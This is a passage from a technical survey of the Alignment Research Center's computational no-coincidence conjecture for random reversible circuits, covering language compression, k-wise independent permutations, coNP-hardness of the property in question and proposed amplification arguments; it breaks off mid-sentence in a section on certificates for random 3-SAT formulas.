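Complexity theorists have studied a closely related problem called language compression. Given a set of strings $A$, they look for short descriptions of its members that an efficient algorithm can use, usually with access to an oracle that instantly decides whether a string is in $A$.

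Many results concern programs that recognise a string instead of printing it. In *Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Revisited*, Buhrman and Fortnow (1997) identify a member of $A$ by its remainder. If the members of $A$ are read as whole numbers, each member $x$ has a fairly small prime $q$ such that no other member leaves the same remainder as $x$ when divided by $q$. The description of $x$ consists of $q$ and the remainder. A program given both accepts a string if it is in $A$ and leaves that remainder, so it accepts only $x$. The description takes about $2\log_2|A|$ bits, where $|A|$ is the number of members. Under an unproved hardness assumption, Vinodchandran and Zimand reduce this to about $\log_2|A|$ bits for a large class of sets, which includes the set of circuits with P.

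Fingerprints alone are useless as advice. The verifier can calculate the circuit's remainder, but every circuit matches its own fingerprint, whether or not it has P. A fingerprint identifies a single circuit only among those that have P, and the verifier cannot check that the given circuit is one of them. A program that prints the circuit avoids this problem because it can print only one circuit, which is the property the counting argument depends on.

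Buhrman and Fortnow prove that recognizing a string in polynomial time and printing it in polynomial time always need descriptions of nearly the same length if and only if an efficient algorithm can decide satisfiability for formulas with at most one solution. No such algorithm is known.

Another theorem by Vinodchandran and Zimand comes closer, because its decoding algorithm does rebuild the string. It applies to sets with an efficient membership test and again uses a hardness assumption. The compressed form is a fingerprint slightly shorter than the string. The algorithm lists all strings with that fingerprint and tests each until it finds the one in the set. Saving $s$ bits requires testing roughly $2^s$ candidates.

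The compression verifier requires a saving of only eight bits, plus a small multiple of $\log n$ to cover the bits that specify the fingerprint function. A polynomial number of candidates is therefore enough. Applied to circuits, the theorem's proof shows that, under the hardness assumption, if P is rare enough and the decoder can test circuits for P, every large circuit with P has a description that the verifier would accept. This removes the search through $10^{8400000}$ circuits and leaves the test for P as the only slow step.

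However, the argument fails at that step, because it takes up to $2^{2n}$ runs of the circuit by brute force, and a verifier with an efficient test for P would need no advice. Zimand (2011), in *On the optimal compression of sets in PSPACE*, shows that fingerprint programs do not need the oracle if the set is in NP and the program may guess a certificate. This does not help here, because no short certificate is known to prove that a circuit has P, although a single bad input proves that it lacks P.

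On the negative side, Buhrman, Lee and Melkebeek (2005) prove in *Language compression and pseudorandom generators* that for some sets $A$ of strings of length $m$, every randomised decoding scheme needs descriptions of at least about $m - \log_2|A|$ bits, even with a membership oracle. When $A$ has only a few members, this allows almost no compression, because the decoder cannot find them among the other strings. But the bound barely restricts circuits with P, which are so numerous that $m - \log_2|A|$ is at most about 35,000 bits at $n = 100$, out of 27.9 million. The known theorems neither prove that circuits with P have short, fast descriptions nor rule it out.

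### Separating structure from randomness

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a string contains, not how much of it is structure. A random string has nearly the highest possible complexity, yet "it's random" describes everything important about it. Sophistication is an attempt to measure only the structure. In the version that Mota, Aaronson and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication as Randomness Deficiency*, study, it is the number of bits needed to specify a set in which the string is a typical member. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it, the naive sophistication of $x$ is

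$$\min_S \{K(S) : K(x \mid S) > \log_2|S| - c\}.$$

Here $K(x \mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $S$, and $c$ is a small allowance. The condition means that once $S$ is known, only the position of $x$ in $S$ remains to be described.

This fits the ignored-bits example well. Let $S$ be the set of circuits that ignore their first $n$ bits. $S$ has a short description, and a circuit with no other structure is a typical member. About 37% of the circuits in $S$ should have P, so P is no longer outrageous within $S$. Among circuits whose last ten layers repeat the first ten, P is as unlikely as before. A verifier that took a description of such a set as its advice could therefore reject the irrelevant regularities that the compression verifier wrongly accepted, as long as it could estimate how common P is within the set.

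Without limits on computation, though, this idea fails. "The set of all circuits with P" is a very short description of a set whose members all have P. A circuit with no further structure is a typical member, so its formal explanation would be that it has P because it belongs to the set of circuits with P. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) describes a related weakness. The output of any short program that uses randomness almost always has low sophistication, however intricate it looks, and the only known way to produce highly sophisticated strings is through an artificial construction. The paper therefore recommends limiting the resources of both the program that specifies $S$ and the program that picks out $x$.

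Finzi and colleagues develop a version with such limits, which they call epiplexity. From all probability models that can generate and score data within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises the length of the model plus the average length of the data encoded with it. Epiplexity is the length of that model. They prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity, even though a short, fast program produces it. Epiplexity therefore does not count a hidden seed as structure, although the compression verifier does. But it measures random sources of data, not individual strings, so it cannot directly assess a single circuit.

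ARC has considered a different way to take time into account. Its example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed make up a short program that would recreate the network, but only after an enormous computation. ARC suggests that the advice might consist of this program and a series of others, each longer and faster than the one before. ARC calls these ideas half-baked because it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case. It says good toy examples would help greatly, and continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

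## Whether random reversible circuits behave like random permutations

The chance estimate of $e^{-2^n}$ for property P treats a random reversible circuit as a uniformly random permutation. This is literally false, since copied bits alone make P far more common than the estimate implies. Some weaker versions of the comparison are proved and others are conjectured. The proved versions concern the joint behaviour of a small number of inputs, and they imply that P is rare, which ARC expected but did not prove.

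### A few strings at a time

The subject goes back to Gowers (1996), who later proposed the no-coincidence principle. *An Almost m-wise Independent Random Permutation of the Cube* describes a simple way to permute bit strings at random by applying random three-bit gates, one after another, to randomly chosen wires. The resulting permutation sends any $m$ distinct strings to an almost uniformly random sequence of $m$ distinct strings.

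Later papers usually write $k$ for the number of strings. A random permutation is almost $k$-wise independent with error $\varepsilon$ if, for any $k$ distinct inputs, the probability of any event determined by their outputs is within $\varepsilon$ of its probability for a uniformly random permutation. The definition puts no condition on larger sets of inputs.

Three-bit gates are the smallest that work. As Gay and colleagues note, reversible gates on two wires generate only affine permutations, in which each output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits, possibly flipped. A uniformly random affine permutation $C$ is exactly 3-wise independent, but four inputs expose it, because

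$$C(a \oplus b \oplus c) = C(a) \oplus C(b) \oplus C(c).$$

Anyone who has seen three outputs can predict a fourth.

On four or more wires, circuits of three-bit gates compute only even permutations, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. Half of all permutations are odd, but this restriction is harmless here because nobody can tell an even permutation from an odd one without seeing nearly the whole table of outputs.

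### Gates as steps of a random walk

The proofs follow $k$ strings through the circuit together. Each gate acts on all of them, taking one $k$-tuple to another, so a random circuit is a random walk on $k$-tuples. Almost $k$-wise independence means that the distribution of the walk's endpoint barely depends on where the walk started.

For $k = 1$, a single layer of ARC's circuits is enough. Every wire passes through a gate, and a uniformly random gate maps its three input bits to each of the eight possible strings with equal probability, so the layer's output is exactly uniform.

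For $k = 2$, mixing depends on where the two strings disagree. If a gate receives the same three bits from both strings, it gives the same output for both. If it receives different bits, the outputs differ in a pattern equally likely to be any of the seven nonzero ones. A disagreement on a single wire therefore stays on a single wire with probability 3/7 and becomes 12/7 disagreements on average. The disagreements multiply until they cover about half the wires, the same fraction as for two random strings. The walk fails to mix only if they stay few for a long time. With $n = 10$ there are 100 layers, and the chance that a disagreement stays on a single wire through all of them is $(3/7)^{100}$, or about $10^{-37}$.

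For general $k$, one writes the walk's transition probabilities in a matrix. A gate leaves the uniform distribution on $k$-tuples of distinct strings unchanged, so that distribution is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. If the next largest eigenvalue is $1 - \eta$, then $\eta$ is the spectral gap, and each step multiplies the remaining deviation from uniform by at most $1-\eta$. On $N$ wires there are about $2^{Nk}$ tuples, and a walk that starts from one definite tuple is at first very far from uniform. The shrinking has to overcome this, so a sufficient number of gates is of order

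$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(Nk + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Almost all the difficulty lies in finding a lower bound for $\eta$.

### From Gowers's bound to nearly linear ones

Gowers proved that the gap shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial in $N$ and $k$. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026) gives his gate count as $\tilde{O}(N^3k(N^2+k)(N^3+k))$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. At $k = 2$ this is about $N^8$. ARC's circuits have $N = 3n$ wires and only $n^3 = N^3/27$ gates, so Gowers's theorem is much too weak to cover them.

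He and O'Donnell (2024) trace the later improvements in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits*. Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff raised the gap to about $1/(N^2k^2)$, and Brodsky and Hoory raised it to about $1/(N^2k)$. These results, like most later ones, use fewer kinds of gate than ARC does. Each gate is a controlled flip, which leaves two bits unchanged and flips a third when a randomly chosen function of those two equals 1. The Toffoli gate is the controlled flip whose function is AND.

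The early proofs route paths of gates between $k$-tuples and show that no single step lies on too many paths, so the walk has no bottleneck. He and O'Donnell instead adapted a method from quantum physics that builds up from blocks of wires. If the $k$ strings all differ on one block, a random permutation of that block replaces their values there with $k$ different random strings. This is almost the same as choosing every bit in the block independently at random, because $k$ random draws from a large set rarely repeat. Scrambling a second block that overlaps the first then comes close to scrambling all the wires at once. Strings that coincide on a block need separate treatment, but the walk soon leaves such states. The resulting gap is about $1/(Nk)$.

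Two papers from June 2024 reduced the gate count further. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Gretta, He and Pelecanos, 2024) replaced the spectral gap with the log-Sobolev constant, a related quantity for which the starting distance matters much less. The resulting gate count grows only linearly in $k$, but it is multiplied by $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is large when the error $\varepsilon$ must be tiny.

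Chen, Haah and colleagues (2024), in *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits*, use ARC's gate set, with all 40,320 gates equally likely. They start from a small set of even permutations, due to Martin Kassabov, whose random walk has a gap that does not shrink as the number of wires grows. They build each of these permutations from about $N$ elementary gates, then show that random gates do nearly as well, with a gap at least of order $1/N^3$ for every $k$ and close to $1/N$ if $k$ is not too large. Their error is also multiplicative, so each possible set of outputs has a probability within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the right one.

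| Result | Gates | Size that suffices | Limit on $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers | three-bit, random wires | $\tilde{O}(N^3k(N^2+k)(N^3+k))$ gates | – |
| Hoory and colleagues | controlled flips, random wires | $\tilde{O}(N^2k^2)(Nk+\log\frac1\varepsilon)$ gates | about $2^{N/4}$ |
| Brodsky and Hoory | controlled flips, random wires | $O(N^2k)(Nk+\log\frac1\varepsilon)$ gates | $2^N-2$ |
| He and O'Donnell | controlled flips, random wires | $\tilde{O}(Nk)(Nk+\log\frac1\varepsilon)$ gates | $2^N-2$ |
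| Gretta and colleagues | controlled flips, random wires | $\tilde{O}(Nk\log\frac1\varepsilon)$ gates | $2^{N/50}$ |
| Chen and colleagues | all 40,320, random wires | $\tilde{O}(N(Nk+\log\frac1\varepsilon))$ gates | about $2^{N/6.1}$ |
| Gay and colleagues | controlled flips, neighbouring wires on a line | $(Nk+\log\frac1\varepsilon)\tilde{O}(k)$ layers | $2^N-2$ |

For $k = 2$ and an error of $2^{-N}$, the bounds from Brodsky and Hoory and from Hoory and colleagues are of order $N^3$ gates, so whether they cover ARC's circuits depends on constants and logarithmic factors. The 2024 bounds are of order $N^2$ up to logarithmic factors, well below the size of ARC's circuits.

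Gay and colleagues were interested in ciphers that are easy to build in hardware, so their gates act on neighbouring wires in a fixed layout. With the wires on a line, the number of layers must grow in proportion to $N$, or the wires at the two ends cannot affect each other. On a square grid, the circuits need only about $\sqrt{N}\,k^3$ layers, with an error of $2^{-\sqrt{N}k}$. ARC's random wiring spreads influence much faster. Each layer can triple the number of wires that a given bit affects, so at $n = 100$ one bit could reach all 300 wires within six of the circuit's ten thousand layers.

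### Pseudorandomness is still a conjecture

Cryptographers want more than independence for a fixed $k$, because a pseudorandom permutation must pass every efficient test, and each test may examine any polynomial number of inputs. The Alignment Research Center cites a conjecture that random reversible circuits with about $n$ layers are pseudorandom permutations. None of the theorems in the table proves this.

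Such theorems cannot be enough by themselves, because the circuits contain too few random bits. Specifying one of ARC's circuits at $n = 100$ takes about 27.9 million random bits, while a random permutation's outputs on $k$ inputs contain nearly $300k$. So these circuits cannot be almost $k$-wise independent for $k$ much above 93,000, and a computer can easily examine more inputs than that.

Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that a composition of simple local steps is pseudorandom if it is 4-wise independent up to a tiny error. 3-wise independence is not enough, because affine permutations are 3-wise independent but not pseudorandom. All known efficient attacks on ciphers built from local steps failed once the ciphers were 4-wise independent. He and O'Donnell observed that the conjecture, combined with their own theorem, would imply that random circuits with about $N$ layers are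 pseudorandom.

*When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) disproved the conjecture. It constructed a random local step, in which each output bit depends on a constant number of input bits, whose repeated composition is 4-wise independent but not pseudorandom. The construction also works for $k$-wise independence with any constant $k$. Because the step is specially designed, the result does not show that uniformly random three-bit gates fail to produce pseudorandom permutations. But it removes one of the main arguments that they do produce them, and it is another case in which the absence of known attacks was poor evidence that none exist.

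The narrower claim about random three-bit gates, known as the Gowers conjecture, is still wide open, according to the 2026 paper on quantum processes. A proof would imply that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and therefore that P and NP are different. The same paper uses a random sequence of one- and two-qubit gates to refute a quantum version of the 4-wise conjecture. That counterexample also works only for a constant $k$, and the paper suggests studying reversible circuits for which $k$ grows with the number of wires.

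If one-way functions exist, reversible circuits can be designed to compute pseudorandom permutations, as He and O'Donnell show. It is still open whether circuits of randomly chosen gates also compute them.

### Counting hits

ARC's conjecture requires something different from pseudorandomness. An input is a hit if both it and its output end in $n$ zeros. A circuit has property P exactly when its number of hits, $H$, is 0.

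There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. In one of ARC's circuits, the output for any single input is exactly uniform, so each is a hit with probability $2^{-n}$, and the average of $H$ is exactly $2^n$. The variance depends only on pairs of inputs. For a uniformly random permutation it is slightly less than $2^n$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, and here it gives

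$$\Pr[H = 0] \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{(\mathbb{E}H)^2} < \frac{2^n}{2^{2n}} = 2^{-n}.$$

If the circuit is only almost pairwise independent, with error $\varepsilon$, each of the roughly $2^{4n}$ ordered pairs of inputs can add up to $\varepsilon$ to the variance. Dividing by $2^{2n}$ gives

$$\Pr[H = 0] \le 2^{-n} + 2^{2n}\varepsilon.$$

So $k = 2$ is enough, provided the error is much smaller than $2^{-2n}$. With a multiplicative error, the extra term is a small multiple of $\varepsilon$.

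This last condition needs checking because the theorems cover slightly different circuits from ARC's. Chen and colleagues choose the wires of each gate independently, whereas each of ARC's layers divides all the wires among $n$ gates. A layer mixes at least as well as one independently placed gate, but that comparison alone gives an error of about $e^{-cn/\log^3 n}$ after $n^2$ layers, for some constant $c$. This error is no longer small when multiplied by $2^{2n}$.

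The result of Gay and colleagues for whole layers completes the argument. At $k = 2$, their gap per layer does not depend on the number of wires. Their layers consist of controlled flips on neighbouring wires, but allowing all 40,320 gates can only scramble the bits more thoroughly. ARC's random wiring is an average over relabelled copies of the neighbouring layout, and this averaging shrinks the gap by at most a constant factor. After $n^2$ layers, the error is therefore of order $e^{-cn^2}$ times at most an exponential in $n$, which is far below $2^{-2n}$ for large $n$.

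Thus, the share of ARC's random circuits with P is at most about $2^{-n}$. For large $n$, this is well below the 1% that ARC's wording allows, so that wording is equivalent to the alternative that counts only circuits without P towards the 99%.

The theorem gives no explicit constant, so it does not determine exactly how large $n$ must be. The $(3/7)^{100}$ calculation suggests that the error is already negligible at $n = 10$, where $2^{-n}$ is about one in a thousand.

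### How much further the bound can go

At $n = 100$, the second-moment bound shows that the share of circuits with P is below about $10^{-30}$, and the last-wire pattern shows that it is above $10^{-15441}$. The true share could be anywhere between these bounds.

Considering more inputs together narrows it. For even $k$, the same argument with the $k$th power of the deviation from the average gives a main term of roughly $2^{-nk/2}$, as long as the error stays small when multiplied by about $2^{nk}$. Gay and colleagues' gap per layer is about $1/k$, so with $n^2$ layers $k$ can be as large as about $\sqrt{n}$. The bound is then roughly $2^{-n^{1.5}}$, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent.

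If the gap per layer did not shrink with $k$, then $k$ could be proportional to $n$. The upper bound would then have an exponent proportional to $n^2$, like the lower bound of $\tfrac12 \times 35^{-n^2}$ from the last wire. *Random unitary circuits with constant spectral gap* (Baer and Haah, 2026) proves such a gap for quantum circuits with random two-qubit gates on neighbouring qubits, but its theorem does not apply to reversible gates. For a variant of ARC's distribution that also has $n^3$ gates but places each one independently, Chen and colleagues' bound allows $k$ to be nearly proportional to $n$, so the exponent is known to be of order $n^2$ up to logarithms.

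The theorems support the chance estimate of $e^{-2^n}$ only indirectly, by showing that random circuits have no detectable structure in how they act on small sets of inputs.

Pseudorandomness would not make P rare either. Consider a permutation drawn uniformly from those that have P. A test that examines $q$ inputs can distinguish it from a random permutation only where the random one would have produced a hit, which happens with probability at most about $q/2^n$. At $n = 100$, a billion inputs would reveal the difference with probability below $10^{-20}$. A collection of permutations that all have P could therefore pass every efficient test of its inputs and outputs. Pairwise independence rules out such a collection because its error is exponentially small, whereas these permutations have an error of $2^{-n}$ on even a single input ending in zeros.

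### Distributions that would spoil the conjecture

These results depend on the depth of the circuits. Suppose ARC had used one layer instead of $n^2$. About $n/27$ gates would then have all three wires among the last $n$. Such a gate receives 000 on every relevant input, and a hit is possible only if it returns 000, which happens with probability 1/8. About $2n/9$ gates would have two wires among the last $n$, and each of these makes hits impossible with probability 15/28.

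Across all the gates, the fraction of one-layer circuits that lack P is roughly $0.8^n$, or about two in ten billion at $n = 100$. With only one layer, P would therefore be normal and need no explanation, and the conjecture as worded would be false. By the second-moment argument, a number of layers proportional to $n$ is enough to avoid this, so ARC's $n^2$ leaves a wide margin.

The opposite failure occurs in circuits made only of Toffoli gates, which cannot satisfy P at any depth. A Toffoli gate changes a string only if at least two of its bits are 1, so these circuits fix every string with at most one 1. Of these strings, $2n+1$ end in $n$ zeros, and each is a hit.

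The independence theorems do not apply to Toffoli-only circuits, which fail even at $k = 1$ because they never change the all-zeros string. Controlled flips can change it, since half of the sixteen possible functions flip the third bit when the other two are 0. He and O'Donnell cite a classical theorem that controlled flips can produce every even permutation, so they can change any string.

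## How far the conjecture stands from NP = coNP

If a verifier accepted every circuit with property P and no others, NP would equal coNP. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that there is a verifier that accepts every circuit with property P but may also wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. ARC considers this weakening natural and, as far as it knows, new. Much of the disagreement about the conjecture is over how much easier verification becomes when these errors are allowed.

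### Deciding P is coNP-hard

A problem is coNP-hard if an efficient algorithm can translate every question in coNP into it. Translating one sufficiently general question is enough to prove this, and ARC uses the question of whether a given circuit is unsatisfiable.

Take an ordinary circuit $C$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit. Divide $3n$ wires into blocks $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $n$ bits each, and define

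$$C'(x,y,z) = \begin{cases}(x,\,y,\,z) & \text{if } C(x)=1,\\ (x,\,y,\,\bar z) & \text{if } C(x)=0,\end{cases}$$

where $\bar z$ is $z$ with every bit flipped. $C'$ is reversible, because $x$ comes out unchanged and applying $C'$ twice restores $z$.

P concerns only inputs whose last block is all zeros. If $C(x)=1$, the output's last block is also all zeros, which violates P. If $C(x)=0$, the output ends in $n$ ones. So $C'$ has P exactly when $C$ is unsatisfiable.

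ARC's footnote has this backwards, with P true if and only if $C$ is satisfiable, which would make P NP-hard instead of coNP-hard. ARC correctly calls P coNP-hard in the main text of its post. P is also in coNP, since a single bad input shows that a circuit lacks it. P is therefore coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP.

### Building the circuit with borrowed bits

ARC defines $C'$ as a function but doesn't specify its gates. Calculating $C(x)$ normally takes scratch wires that start at 0, but $C'$ has only its $3n$ wires. The $y$ block can still serve as scratch space if its bits are treated as borrowed, meaning that they start with unknown values, which must be restored by the end.

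Suppose we want to flip a bit $t$ exactly when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1, using only Toffoli gates and a borrowed bit $w$. Four gates are enough:

1. Flip $t$ if $w$ and $c$ are both 1.
2. Flip $w$ if $a$ and $b$ are both 1.
3. Flip $t$ if $w$ and $c$ are both 1.
4. Flip $w$ if $a$ and $b$ are both 1.

If $a$ and $b$ are not both 1, then $w$ never changes, and the two operations on $t$ cancel. If both are 1, then $w$ has different values in steps 1 and 3, so $t$ flips once when $c$ is 1 and not at all when $c$ is 0. Step 4 restores $w$. The starting value of $w$ makes no difference.

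The same trick extends to longer ANDs, using about one borrowed bit and four gates for each extra condition. This covers 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability where the formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three variables or their negations. 3-SAT is as hard as satisfiability for general circuits. If the formula has more clauses than $y$ has bits, one can add unused variables until $y$ is long enough.

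For a deep circuit, nested borrowing multiplies the number of gates at every level. An easier construction works because P depends only on inputs in which $z$ is all zeros. The circuit can use most of $z$ as clean scratch space, calculate $C(x)$ there, flip one remaining bit of $z$ if $C(x) = 0$, and then run the calculation backwards to clear the scratch bits. This circuit differs from ARC's $C'$ on inputs in which $z$ is not all zeros, but it has P for exactly the same circuits $C$.

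Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, studies whether two reversible circuits agree on all inputs, scratch wires included. Hardness is less obvious for this problem than for the version that ignores the scratch wires. Jordan proves hardness using Barrington's theorem, which shows how to simulate shallow formulas with sequences of permutations.

Adding gates that do nothing can give these circuits the same shape as the ones ARC draws at random, so P is coNP-complete even for circuits of that shape.

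### If the verifier could make no mistakes

ARC notes that changing 99% to 100% would make its conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. The intended 100% version is that the verifier accepts every circuit with P and rejects every circuit without it, whatever the advice. The verifier can't reject 100% of random circuits, because some of them have P and it must accept those.

If such a verifier exists, the advice it accepts is a short, infallible certificate that a circuit has P. One could then certify that an ordinary circuit is unsatisfiable by translating it into a reversible circuit as above and supplying the advice for that circuit. Every question in coNP would therefore have short certificates for "yes", so coNP would equal NP.

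Conversely, suppose NP = coNP. Then P, which is in coNP, is also in NP, so every circuit with P has a short certificate. A verifier that checks these certificates makes no mistakes. It also satisfies ARC's actual conjecture, because for large $n$ far fewer than 1% of random circuits have P.

NP = coNP implies the conjecture, so refuting the conjecture would prove that NP and coNP differ. It would also prove that P and NP differ, because if P equalled NP, every problem in NP or coNP would have an efficient algorithm and the two classes would be the same.

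The most obvious flaw in the conjecture's wording would have been for the property P to be common among random circuits, but the independence theorems rule that out at large $n$. Any other flaw that made the conjecture false would also give a proof that P ≠ NP, so an easy one is unlikely. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post from June 2026, judges that circuit complexity and proof complexity have stalled far short of such a proof and that no viable approach exists. A realistic attempt to refute the conjecture would therefore start from an unproved assumption, such as the security of some form of cryptography.

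NP = coNP implies the conjecture, but the converse is not known to hold. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would leave the conjecture open, and as far as anyone knows, a proof of the conjecture would leave NP versus coNP open.

### Why ARC expects NP ≠ coNP and still believes the conjecture

A commenter asked whether ARC had any reason to think its conjecture much more likely than NP = coNP. Hilton answered that ARC also expects NP and coNP to differ, and that the gap between 99% and 100% matters because 99% of random objects look random, but not all of them do. For example, the share of zeros in a random string of ten million bits has less than a one in a billion chance of falling outside the range from 49.9% to 50.1%. Some strings do fall outside it, including the string of all zeros.

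A verifier that is allowed no mistakes has to determine whether each circuit has P. ARC's verifier only has to detect some non-random feature that could give the circuit P. Hilton suggests that it could begin by counting the gates of each type and accept any circuit whose proportions are unusual.

This simple test handles every circuit that the hardness proof produces. Half of the 40,320 possible gates are even permutations, so a random circuit with a million gates has about 500,000 even ones, with a standard deviation of 500. If the verifier accepts any circuit whose count differs from 500,000 by more than 3,000, it wrongly accepts about two random circuits in a billion. At $n = 100$, a circuit that encodes a formula of a hundred clauses needs a few thousand working gates. The rest of the million do nothing, and a gate that does nothing is an even permutation, so nearly all the circuit's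 gates are even and the verifier accepts it without checking whether the formula is satisfiable.

The hardness of P therefore does not carry over to the conjecture, because it comes from circuits that look nothing like random ones, and the verifier may accept all of those. To threaten the conjecture, someone would have to encode a hard problem in circuits that are indistinguishable from random ones even to a verifier with helpful advice.

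Neyman calls the conjecture "spicy" and says that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. Asked how he knew, he said that he had done his doctorate in Columbia's theory group and had discussed the conjecture with a few professors. He did not report their reasons, so it's hard to tell whether they had an argument against the 99% version or doubted it because it resembles NP = coNP, which they also doubted. Because NP = coNP implies the conjecture, a consistent person must think the conjecture at least as likely as NP = coNP, but someone who is nearly sure that the classes differ can still think the conjecture very unlikely.

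### Amplification

The difference between 99% and 100% might not matter much if a verifier that errs on 1% of circuits could always be improved. Glauber De Bona explored this in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. A circuit is a false positive if it lacks P but the verifier accepts it when given some short advice. De Bona starts with a verifier $V_0$ whose false positives make up at most 1% of the random circuits that lack P.

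The set of false positives, $B_0$, is in NP. A short certificate that a circuit is a false positive consists of an advice string that makes $V_0$ accept the circuit and an input on which the circuit violates P.

Having P is coNP-complete, so lacking P is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm $f_0$ can therefore translate any circuit $C$ into a circuit $f_0(C)$ that lacks P exactly when $C$ is in $B_0$.

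The new verifier, $V_1$, reads two advice strings. It accepts $C$ if $V_0$ accepts $C$ with the first string and $f_0(C)$ with the second. So the set of circuits that $V_1$ can accept is the intersection of two sets in NP.

$V_1$ still accepts every circuit with P, because the circuit's translation also has P and $V_0$ accepts both when given suitable advice. $V_1$ wrongly accepts a circuit without P only if $V_0$ wrongly accepts both the circuit and its translation, which also lacks P. So $V_1$ cannot have more false positives than $V_0$, but it might have just as many.

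To guarantee an improvement, De Bona assumes what he calls Reduction-Regularity. There is some fixed $\delta > 0$ such that, for any set of false positives this small, one can choose the translation so that at least a fraction $\delta$ of them translate to circuits outside the set. $V_0$ rejects those translations, so $V_1$ rejects the original circuits. The same step applied to $V_1$ gives $V_2$, and so on. After $m$ rounds, the error is at most

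$$0.01 \times (1-\delta)^m.$$

If $\delta = 1/2$, fourteen rounds reduce the error from 1% to below one in a million. If $\delta = 1/10$, it takes 88.

The running time grows much faster than the number of rounds. Each new verifier runs the previous one on a translated circuit, which may be far larger than the original. If translating a circuit of size $s$ takes time $s^\gamma$, each round multiplies the exponent in the running-time bound by $\gamma$, so $m$ rounds multiply it by $\gamma^m$. With $\gamma = 2$, the fourteen rounds multiply it by 16,384. The bound is still polynomial for any fixed error $\varepsilon$, so the stronger conjecture follows, but the bound is exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$. De Bona admits that even a constant $\gamma$ may be too optimistic. The standard translation encodes a complete run of the verifier, and each verifier is slower than the last.

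Reduction-Regularity may also be false. De Bona finds it reasonable because a translation that goes through satisfiability should remove the structure that made the original circuit a false positive. But the translation also adds structure. The one described earlier leaves almost every gate doing nothing, and a verifier that starts by counting gates accepts all of its outputs. With that verifier, no false positive would disappear, and $\delta$ would be zero for that translation. A useful translation would have to turn many false positives into circuits that look random enough for the verifier to reject, which is much harder than preserving the answer to a yes-or-no question. Hilton wrote that he saw no reason why the assumption should be true.

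De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture false, but his result isn't strong evidence against it. Hilton finds the amplified version plausible when the dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ is exponential, and says that an unconditional proof of it would not reduce his confidence much.

### How small the error could be

In the discussion below his post, De Bona mentioned the stronger assumption that the original $V_0$ rejects a fixed fraction of the translated circuits in every round. The final verifier would then run $V_0$ only once on the original circuit and once on each of $m$ translations. If the translations did not become slower from round to round, the running time would grow only in proportion to $m$, and therefore to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

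Neyman replied that amplification this efficient would make ARC's conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits, about $2^{27.9\text{ million}}$ of the standard shape at $n = 100$. Once the error falls below one divided by that number, not even one circuit can be a false positive. With $\delta = 1/2$ this takes about 28 million rounds. The number of rounds grows roughly as $n^3 \log n$, so the verifier would still run in polynomial time. Neyman thinks the two statements are unlikely to be equivalent in a way that is easy to show, which is a reason to doubt the stronger assumption.

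He suspects that the 99% could become "all but exponentially small probability". At $n = 100$ that might mean an error of $2^{-100}$, which is still above zero. The conjecture would become implausible well before the error reached zero, as hiding a small formula in a mostly random circuit shows.

A 3-SAT formula much smaller than $n$ can be encoded in a standard circuit. The first few layers flip the last bit unless the input satisfies the formula. In every later layer, the gate on the last wire leaves that bit unchanged, and everything else is chosen at random. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the last bit always flips, so the circuit has P. If the formula is satisfiable, many inputs ending in zeros keep their last bit at 0. The random layers should then send some of these inputs to outputs that end in $n$ zeros, so the circuit almost certainly lacks P.

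One gate in 70 leaves a given bit unchanged, so circuits of this kind make up about

$$70^{-n^2}$$

of all standard circuits, if we ignore the few layers that hold the formula. A verifier whose error was well below this could be fooled by only a small part of the family. A checker could then test the formula by choosing the random layers itself and asking for advice about the resulting circuit. For an unsatisfiable formula, good advice would always exist. For a satisfiable one, it would rarely exist.

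Every question in coNP would then have short certificates that are reliable except with a small probability over the checker's random choices. Complexity theorists find this nearly as implausible as NP = coNP, because it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes built on NP, to its second level. If they are right, no verifier for the conjecture can have an error far below $70^{-n^2}$, which is roughly $2^{-61{,}000}$ at $n = 100$. ARC asks only for an error of 1%, and this argument gives no reason to doubt that a verifier could do much better.

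### Certificates for random formulas

The best-known results on certificates for random problems relax the opposite requirement. A random 3-SAT formula with more than about 4.27 clauses per variable is almost certainly unsatisfiable. In 2002 Uriel Feige hypothesized that, when the number of clauses is a large constant times the number of variables, no efficient algorithm can confirm that most such formulas are unsatisfiable without ever wrongly confirming it for a satisfiable one.

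In 2006 Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed that short certificates exist for almost all random formulas with $n$ variables and at least about $n^{1.4}$ clauses. For a million variables, that is about 250 million clauses. The algorithms known at the time for refuting such formulas needed about $n^{1.5}$ clauses, or a billion. Between these two clause counts, almost all formulas had short certificates, but nobody knew how to find them efficiently.

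Their certificate derives a contradiction from the assumption that some assignment satisfies every clause. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the shares of clauses in which it makes one, two or three of the three terms true. A calculation with the eigenvalues of certain matrices confirms that any assignment makes about half of all terms true, and that two terms in the same clause disagree about half the time. Hence, approximately,

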